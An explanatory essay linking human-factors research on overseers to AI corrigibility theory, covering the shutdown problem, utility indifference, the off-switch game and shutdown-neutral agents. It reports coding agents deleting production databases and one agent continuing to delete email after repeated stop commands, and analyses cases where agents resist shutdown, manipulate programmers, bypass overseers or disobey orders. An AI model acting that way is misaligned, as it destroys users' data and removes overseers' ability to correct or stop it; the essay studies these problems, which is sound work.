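# Human-factors research and the overseer assumed in AI corrigibility proposals

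## What a human must do for an off switch to work

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with future, more capable systems in mind. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, so a capable system has a default reason to prevent both. The simplest case is the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that stops when its programmers press a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

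An off switch also needs an overseer, the person or group who watches an AI system and can approve, correct or stop it. Engineers and psychologists in human-factors research, the study of how people perform when they work with machines, have studied people in this position for decades, in places such as cockpits and power-station control rooms. An ordinary accident with a coding agent shows why designing an off switch requires both human-factors and corrigibility research.

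### An agent deletes a database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs commands on a user's behalf (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*). He was using Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as absent and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, knew that this made no sense, and stopped the agent.

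Some duplicates already existed, so Grigorev told the agent to find and delete them. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live infrastructure of a separate course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then output a message that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the duplicates another way. That looked logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it a day later.

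Nothing in his account suggests that the agent would have resisted a second stop. It had obeyed one earlier the same evening.

### From the fault to the stop

Between a fault and a successful stop lie six steps.

| Step | Depends mainly on | "terraform destroy" |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is visible | The agent and its interface | The message named the command, but not what it would delete |
| The person notices it | The person | He read the message and missed the change of state file |
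| The person understands it | The person | He thought the command covered only duplicates |
| The person decides to stop | The person | He decided to let it run |
| The person acts in time | The person, and the agent's speed | He did not try |
| The system stops | The agent and the machinery around it | Untested |

A failure at any one step can lose the database. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole chain then works about 53% of the time (0.9^6). If the agent always obeys, the last step is certain and the figure rises to 59%.

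Full corrigibility requires more than obedience. Soares and colleagues also require that the agent not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and that it tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Both requirements protect the first step in the chain, but an agent can still leave out the sign of trouble without deceiving anybody. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as air trapped under pressure around the lung. When told to report everything significant, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in between 8% and 53% of cases, depending on the model. Those rates need not carry over to coding, but the mechanism may. An agent told to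 clean up duplicates could report on duplicates and nothing else.

The fifth step can fail no matter how alert the person is. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small car-rental software firm, deleted the firm's production database and backups with a single call to its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the provider's system required no confirmation. The provider later recovered the data. In another case, covered in TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, Claude Code reportedly wiped 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

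One remedy is to make the agent wait for permission. Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code has settings for this, although some programmers prefer fewer requests to save time. Waiting removes the deadline from the fifth step, but it doesn't help with the three steps before it, and Grigorev had a warning of sorts in the agent's message.

In a failure at the sixth step, the person does everything right but the system carries on. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to seek her approval before acting. It started deleting messages anyway and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she ended the program at the computer that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She wrote in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director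 Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* that she could not stop it from her phone. Yue attributed the failure to the agent losing the approval instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long working record to fit the model's limits.

### Two claims about correction

For an off switch to work, the agent must accept correction, and the correction must arrive when needed. Either condition can hold without the other. Grigorev's agent accepted the correction he gave it, but a later one that he needed never came. Yue corrected her agent promptly, but it kept deleting.

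Neither accident provides much evidence about the incentives that worried Soares and colleagues. A lost instruction is a software defect and requires no motive to resist. They also point out that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty begins with agents capable enough to disable the button or talk the programmers out of pressing it. So an obedient coding agent in 2026 is weak evidence that the first claim holds for its more capable successors.

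Even strong evidence for the first claim would not support the second. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI agents erodes the abilities an overseer needs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), an EU authority, likewise warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes from automated decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that to intervene, an overseer must both understand that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Corrigibility helps provide that control, but the understanding must come from elsewhere.

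### The overseer as a supervisor

Human-factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that the name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and then turn detailed results into summaries for the boss. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also takes in new information and acts on it without fresh orders. A coding agent that runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command fits this description well. Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a simple case is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open".

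Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. Grigorev's second intervention failed at diagnosis. He was monitoring and read the message, but he misunderstood what the command would do. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system, and may be unable to take in all the relevant facts even with access to them.

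Human-factors research has identified several ways the human part of the chain can fail. People become less likely to detect a rare signal the longer they watch for it, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest interventions and takes away the practice they need to carry them out. An operator in mode confusion is wrong about which mode an automated system is in, and so about what it will do next, much as Grigorev was wrong about which state file Terraform was using.

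### Stopping in seconds, revising over weeks

Soares and colleagues want an agent that tolerates attempts to turn it off and attempts to alter it. These two kinds of correction are different jobs, done on different timescales. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system using records that may cover days or weeks. Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle has a similar structure, with small adjustments in a fast inner loop and feedback from learning to planning in a slow outer loop.

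An emergency stop usually falls to one person with partial information and very little time, and it leaves the underlying fault in place. A revision comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it, but the people making it can read the logs, ask colleagues and change their minds. After the accident, Grigorev took away the agent's permission to execute commands. He also made three revisions that do not depend on his being alert at eleven at night: he switched on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up a nightly job that restores a copy of the database to check that the backup works.

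The human-factors finding that attention declines over a long watch matters far more for an emergency stop than for a considered revision of the system. A mistaken understanding of what the system is doing can undermine either. An agent might also tolerate a pause but resist retraining, and a slow revision would give a capable, incorrigible agent weeks to influence the people deciding on it.

### Scoring an overseer

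To judge whether an overseer corrects an agent when needed, one has to count needless stops as well as missed faults. Signal detection theory counts both, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this framework, each action the agent proposes is good or bad, and the overseer stops it or lets it run.

| | Bad action | Good action |
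|---|---|---|
| **Overseer stops it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Overseer lets it run** | Miss | Correct pass |

The hit rate, H, is the share of bad actions that the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good actions stopped. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure when bad actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is bad, an overseer who never stops anything is right 99.9% of the time.

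Two further quantities come from these rates. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the overseer can tell bad actions from good ones. The decision criterion, c, measures how much suspicion it takes before the overseer stops an action. In the basic version of the theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. A lower c means a greater readiness to stop.

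An overseer who stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A second overseer, who stops 50% of bad actions and 0.5% of good ones, has the same d′ but a c of 1.28. The equal d′ means the second distinguishes bad actions from good ones as well as the first does, and the higher c means he requires more evidence before he stops an action. Over a thousand actions, one of them bad, the first makes about 100 needless stops and the second makes about five.

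Whether an overseer is doing the job properly depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies signal detection theory to people who work with automated classifiers, and assigns a value to each of the four outcomes, which here are stopping or allowing a good or bad action. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio, β. The overseer should stop an action when the evidence is at least β times as probable if the action is bad as it is if the action is good.

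β = (good actions ÷ bad actions) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a miss)

If one action in a thousand is bad, her threshold is right when a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, and his is right when it is about 37 times as bad. For a production database without backups, hers is probably closer to right. But she will interrupt her agent about a hundred times for every fault she has a chance to catch, so a working programmer would understandably drift towards his.

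Sensitivity and criterion can move separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as overseers and accept or reject another assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with the assistant's account of its own checking, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible overseer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That overseer would have looked almost perfect if judged only by its hit rate. These overseers were models, and people may well shift in the other direction.

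## Proposals that treat the button press as given

The hit rate and false-alarm rate describe how well an overseer judges when to stop an agent. The founding model of the shutdown problem has no equivalent of either rate and uses one set of probabilities to represent everything the overseer sees, thinks and does.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues divide the problem into three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The agent's probability of observing o after taking a₁ is written p(o; a₁), and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

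The programmers start with two utility functions. Uₙ is their first attempt to write down the agent's normal goals, and it may contain mistakes. Uₛ rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function, U, that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
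4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises Uₙ.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions, scoring the agent by Uₙ if nobody presses the button and by Uₛ if somebody does, makes the agent care whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. It will try to keep the programmers away from the button, by deceit or by force. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed instead. An agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

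### The correction term

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, closes the gap between the two cases. After a press, the agent receives Uₛ plus a correction:

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here E is the expected value, given the first action and whether the button was pressed. The first part of the correction adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing a press. With the values 10 and 2, the correction is 8, and the agent expects 10 with or without a press.

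If q is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is q × 10 + (1 − q) × 10, which is 10 for any q. The agent will therefore not give up any Uₙ to change q. After a press, the correction is a constant that the second action cannot affect, so the agent maximizes Uₛ by shutting down.

Soares and colleagues prove both results and also prove that the method fails the fourth desideratum. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

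### An overseer who may be asleep

This model represents the person at the button only through p(o; a₁). It has no term for whether she is watching, what she understands, or whether the agent's action deserved a stop. The theorems hold equally for a programmer who catches nine harmful actions in ten and one who misses almost all of them. They establish that the agent will not sacrifice utility to change how often the programmer presses the button, and that it will shut down when she does.

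If nobody presses the button, the agent keeps maximising Uₙ, even where Uₙ is wrong. The programmers wanted a button because they did not trust Uₙ, so a sleeping overseer leaves them with the risk the button was meant to address.

An alert overseer creates a different problem. In an example from *Corrigibility*, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so simply watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The correction for a press gives the agent the value it would expect without one. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and warn that it could lead to wild gambles.

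A person could replace the arm. Suppose a programmer reliably presses the button when a gamble goes wrong, and the agent must choose between the coin toss and a certain 6. The agent values the toss at 10 and takes it. If the programmer is asleep, the lack of a press gives no information about the coin, so the toss is worth 5 and the agent takes the 6. The theorems hold whether or not the overseer is alert, but an alert overseer can make the agent more reckless.

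*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) presents a later design that meets all five desiderata. Its test case is an agent that runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones, until the public presses a button that makes petrol cars unprofitable. An ordinary agent diverts production into lobbying to delay the press, and Holtman's correction removes the incentive to do so. But the simulated public always presses the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent lobbies. The mathematics combines people, their institutions and the weather into one transition probability. Holtman recognises the gap this leaves. He warns that finding a loophole in the agent's goals "might not always be a survivable event" and urges designers to make the original goals as safe as possible too.

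### The button as a toy

Soares and colleagues say twice that they do not expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents. They study the button as a small, formal example of the wider problem of building a capable agent that has no incentive to resist or deceive the people correcting it.

Someone asking whether a utility function creates a motive to resist can reasonably hold everything else fixed, including the reaction times and alarm design that a critic might want in the model. The answer matters because an alert overseer is little use if the agent has disabled the button.

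Treating the button as a stand-in for other forms of correction does little to answer the worry that correction may never come, because somebody must still decide to issue a retraining order or type "stop". Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators "regard as a corrective intervention", which presupposes creators who have noticed something to correct. A more realistic model of the button would still not explain how they notice it. This is not a flaw in the theorems, which do not guarantee a good outcome. But a proof of indifference is not evidence of control, and later proofs about indifference list the overseer's vigilance as a separate condition.

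### Keeping the overseer informed

The informal definition of corrigibility requires more than the five desiderata do. Its rules on deception and on repairing or reporting broken safety measures both concern what the overseer knows. The desiderata cover deception only if it affects the button press, and they omit repair and reporting.

Utility indifference gives an agent no incentive to change the probability of a button press, so the agent has no incentive to repair a broken button or wake a sleeping programmer. The third desideratum, that the agent not cause a press, creates a similar difficulty. If an agent truthfully warns the programmers about its own plan and they press the button in response, the agent has caused the press by being honest.

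In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) removes the ban on causing shutdown requests from his version of the problem. He does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. But he leaves non-deception and repair outside his scope.

Even in full, the notification requirement covers only broken safety measures, and none had broken when Grigorev's agent proposed "terraform destroy". An agent could fully meet the requirement without mentioning that the command applied to a live course platform.

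### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Utility indifference concerns an agent with a fixed utility function. Being interrupted can give an agent that learns by trial and error a motive to avoid interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it learns to stay indoors. A more capable learner might discover that it can disable the button.

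*New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, distinguishes utility indifference from safe interruptibility. The first makes an agent indifferent to changes in its goals, and the second makes it indifferent to interventions in its everyday behaviour.

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as having three components. An initiation function determines when an interruption should start, for example on a signal from a remote control. An interruption policy, such as "stop moving", then temporarily replaces the agent's own. The third component, θ, limits the chance that the interruption takes effect, so that the agent can still explore enough to learn, but θ must rise towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as well as it would if nobody were going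 to interrupt it again.

Some learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will choose the best available action next, so a forced stop does not bias its estimates. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including a forced stop, so it learns to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

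Their definition covers every possible initiation function, including one that interrupts the robot at the edge of every cliff, one that interrupts at random and one that never interrupts. They also note that neither the initiation function nor θ is the probability that a human presses the button. Both are part of the agent and describe what happens after a press. In the proof for the idealised agent, θ at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so even at the millionth step about 7% of presses would not take effect immediately.

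If no one presses the button, the agent keeps learning to maximise its reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so a missed press does less harm than in the 2015 model. It could still let a robot break itself or hurt someone while learning, but it would not leave the robot with the wrong goal.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

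The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach. The theorems that predict trouble with shutdown, including his own, assume that the agent has complete preferences. Roughly, this means that if the agent has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. People often lack complete preferences. For example, someone torn between jobs in Oslo and Lisbon may stay torn after the salary for the Oslo job goes up slightly.

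Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but it has no preference between any one-hour life and any two-hour life. With some further conditions, this implies neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up something it values to make earlier or later shutdown more likely.

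*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents by reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and by preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent learns to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time. In the paper's grid-based games, the agent collects coins until a timer shuts it down, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. The games have no overseer who watches the agent or decides that it should stop.

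The newest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trains two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests whether they would give up points to influence shutdown. In one test, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a 40% chance of a late one. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30% by giving up one point in either case. This would raise the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the speech would score lower at each shutdown time.

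Before training, the average probability of paying was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. That is a large change on a kind of question the models had not seen in training, although full neutrality would bring both figures to zero. The shutdown is again taken as given, this time as a percentage in the prompt.

If no shutdown comes, a neutral agent pursues whatever preferences it has among lives of the same length, and these may be bad. Thornley acknowledges that neutrality can also make an agent reckless, and gives the example of an agent that makes money for its user. It can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it makes another $100 either way. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft only $3, but theft earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent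 steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. That works only if somebody discovers the theft, and the 99% is only the agent's estimate of the chance that somebody will shut it down early.

Thorstad objects that neutrality also reduces performance too much, since the trained agent chooses short and long lives equally often even when a long one would let it collect far more coins. He prefers to add a human to Thornley's model. In his version, a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides whether to interfere with the button, and the agent treats the request as evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. The request is good evidence only if people tend to make it when something is wrong. The off-switch game, an earlier model built on the same idea, can include a human who sometimes errs.

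## The off-switch game and the kind of human error it allows

Utility indifference makes an agent indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to go further and give the agent a reason to leave the overseer in control of the off switch. Their robot tries to maximise the overseer's utility but is unsure what she wants. She knows, but cannot write all of it down. If she presses the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan was bad for her.

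### Three moves

The robot is considering one action, worth U to the overseer, and it moves first. It can act immediately and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. It can tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's move | Overseer presses the switch | Overseer allows the action |
|---|---|---|
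| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Deference means choosing to wait. The incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the value of the robot's best alternative, which is to act if it expects the action to do good on balance and to switch itself off if it does not. The robot waits when Δ is positive.

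The result depends on her decision varying with U. Suppose lightning has a 30% chance of hitting the switch, whatever the robot proposes. If the action is worth 10, waiting is worth 7, so the robot does better to act at once. If the action is worth −10, the robot does better to switch itself off. Waiting is never better than both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues. The robot also gains nothing by waiting for an overseer who presses the switch without regard to the action.

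### An overseer who never errs

Theorem 1 covers a rational overseer, who allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. The robot then never loses by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative, because the overseer blocks the bad outcomes and allows the good ones.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the theorem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. A more confident robot, with a range from −10 to 90, still gains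 slightly by asking, which is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking without asking.

Neth points out that the robot might mishear Alice and take a yes for a no. In the second hotel example, the gain is so small that it disappears if about 1.2% of answers are reversed. He also argues that some agents, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcome, would not value the information in the first place.

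A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the overseer. If it is certain the action is good, it is indifferent between acting and waiting for a perfect overseer's decision, and it will bypass any overseer who might wrongly stop it.

### Misses and false alarms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce human error with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that the car should not offer this passenger an obvious way to switch it off. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell a driving fault from a normal turn. Whether a robot should defer to its overseer therefore depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good the overseer's decisions are.

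The hit rate and false-alarm rate make this trade-off concrete. Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so a robot left to itself would act. Waiting for an overseer with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f is worth 9.5(1 − f) − 5(1 − h), and taking away 4.5 leaves

Δ = 5h − 9.5f

The last column below assumes 1,000 such proposals, 50 of them harmful.

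| Overseer | h | f | Incentive to defer | Robot's choice | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 5 | Waits | 0 |
| Attentive | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.025 | Waits | 5 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.405 | Waits | 45 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 50 |
| Stops too much | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Acts at once | 50 |

Compared with acting without waiting for approval, a false alarm loses the robot a payoff of 10. A miss loses nothing, because the harmful action would have gone ahead anyway. False alarms can therefore make the robot bypass the overseer, while misses alone can at most remove its incentive to wait. The robot will still wait for an overseer who lets through 45 of 50 harmful actions, although her oversight gives her very little protection.

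If the robot consulted her, the overseer who stops too much would catch 45 of the 50 harmful actions, but she would also block 475 good ones. She would prevent 4,500 in harm and lose 4,750 in benefits, so on these numbers bypassing her is in her own interest. However, the numbers are the robot's estimates, and the margin is small. She would be worth consulting if the harm were 106 instead of 100, or if its probability were 5.3% instead of 5%.

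In general, the robot does better by waiting for the overseer when h/f, which measures how strongly a press of the switch suggests that the action is harmful, is above 1.9. This is also the threshold β from signal detection theory, since there are 19 good actions for each bad one and a needless stop is a tenth as bad as a miss. The ratio is 10 for the overseer who approves nearly everything and 1.8 for the one who stops too much. The robot therefore has good reason to obey an inattentive overseer's rare stops. Her inattention gives it little reason to resist correction, but she seldom corrects it when she needs to.

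The robot decides using its estimates of h and f, but the number of harmful actions that go ahead depends on their true values. If the robot expects an attentive overseer but she isn't paying attention, it waits for her decision, and she approves all 50 harmful actions.

Misses do count against deference when the robot already expects the action to be bad. Suppose the probability of harm is 20% and acting has an expected value of −12. Waiting is worth 5.6 if the overseer is attentive but −12 if she approves everything, in which case the robot switches itself off. This protects her only from actions that the robot already expects to be bad, but she needs the switch most when the robot favours a harmful action.

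These results assume that asking does not reduce the payoff. If the delay from each question reduces it by 0.5, the incentive to consult the overseer who approves nearly everything falls from 0.405 to −0.095, and the robot stops asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if sending messages carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility will never defer, even to a rational human. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking. Programmers who turn off permission requests to save time are doing something close to imposing that penalty.

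A designer can make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, past a certain point, extra uncertainty reduces the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A more uncertain robot also asks more often, which does not improve the overseer's hit rate.

### Errors that fade as the stakes rise

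For their analysis of an imperfect human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" overseer, who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/τ))

where τ is the noise level. (They write it β, the symbol used above for the decision threshold.) With τ near zero, she is rational. As τ grows, she approaches a coin toss. They describe her as someone who occasionally makes the wrong decision in "unimportant" situations, and the formula does have that effect. An action worth almost nothing, good or bad, gets through about half the time, while her errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

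For any harmful action, U is negative, so the probability of approval is below one half. When U is −100 and the noise level is 10, the probability is about one in 22,000. The next table gives the probability for the action from the worked example at several noise levels.

| Noise level | Chance she allows the harmful action (−100) | Chance she stops the good one (+10) | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
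| 10 | 0.005% | 27% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 12% | 45% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 27% | 48% | −0.86 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | −2.25 |

At every noise level, the overseer stops at least half of harmful actions. The formula therefore can't represent a person who approves one proposal after another, including the harmful one. The incentive turns negative at a noise level of about 54 because of her false alarms, although she still catches 86% of harmful actions at that level. Experiments that count how many faults people catch when reviewing an agent's work are a better guide to h.

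The formula also assumes that the overseer knows U accurately and errs only in choosing what to do. Such an overseer would have known how much harm "terraform destroy" would do and would almost certainly have stopped it. The formula cannot represent Grigorev's mistake about what the command covered. It also omits how long the overseer has been watching, how many proposals she has already approved, and how rare the harmful ones are.

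A robot that trusted the formula would overestimate how much the overseer's approval tells it. In the worked example, the action has a 5% chance of being harmful. At a noise level of 10, her approval would cut that to about one in 300,000. If she approves everything, the chance is still 5%. This error doesn't affect the outcome of a single round, since the action goes ahead either way, but a robot that learned her preferences from her approvals would repeat the error in later decisions.

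Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the noisy human only as a very simple kind of error, and say that real human decisions are complex and hard to model. Later work has mostly kept her main feature, which is that her mistakes vanish when one option is much better than the other. Benavoli and colleagues try two other kinds of "bounded rationality". The first adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option, which has the same effect. In the second, the human cannot tell two options apart if their values lie within a fixed distance of each other, but otherwise chooses correctly, so she could never approve a disaster by mistake. In both cases, they find that a robot will defer to an imperfect human only if it is uncertain about her utility.

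### Any response curve

The noisy human is an example, and the main theorem about human error does not depend on her. Theorem 2 applies when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of the overseer's probability of approval as the action gets better. C is a correction, in which she overrules what the robot would have done on its own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on the value of the action. The second is what it would lose if her corrections were random. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to approve worse actions more readily, the robot will not defer.

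The proof uses a general property of the normal distribution and works for any smooth response curve, including one measured in an experiment. Suppose the robot expects the action to be good. An overseer who approves everything has a slope of zero and makes no corrections, so Δ is zero, as in the worked example. An overseer who approves 98% of actions whatever their value also has a slope of zero, but she corrects the robot at random 2% of the time, so Δ is −0.02μ.

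The restriction to normal distributions is more awkward, because a normal distribution cannot describe an action that is nearly always fine and occasionally ruinous, which is the case an off switch is largely for. The action in the worked example has a 5% chance of harm, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 24. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 43% chance of harm.

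*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) assumes neither a normally distributed belief nor a noisy human. It shows that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good, and the same probability if it is bad. In the worked example these are 0.95, 10, −100, 1 − f and h. Because the last two are separate, the model can represent an overseer who is almost always right about good actions and almost always wrong about bad ones.

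To keep the analysis within game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as a rational player who is trying to minimise utility. Benavoli and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and it is counterintuitive as psychology, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options a wrong choice is always the worse one. A more serious limit is that the five numbers are fixed before the robot moves. Wängberg and colleagues mention that people may err because they cannot process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading, but in their model the robot cannot make its overseer slower or less careful by asking too often.

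A robot may defer more, rather than less, as human judgement gets worse. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model two robots that share a human supervisor who is right with a fixed probability. If the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, then under some conditions one of them seeks supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable. How often agents seek supervision is therefore a poor measure of how reliable their overseer is.

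### Human error as a reason to disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives orders instead of approving proposals. The robot infers her preferences from these orders, some of which are mistaken, and decides each time whether to obey. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is driving too fast in snow, but not when a child accidentally switches on manual mode.

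"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is not, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. Its eventual advantage over an always obedient robot is larger when her decisions are worse, although noisier orders also take longer to learn from. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed her only when she gave the best possible order.

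This result is uncomfortable for corrigibility because good evidence that people make mistakes becomes a reason for the robot to overrule them. The kind of mistake matters, because a robot has grounds to ignore the toddler, who presses the switch for no reason, but, as the worked example showed, no grounds to ignore the stops ordered by an overseer who misses faults.

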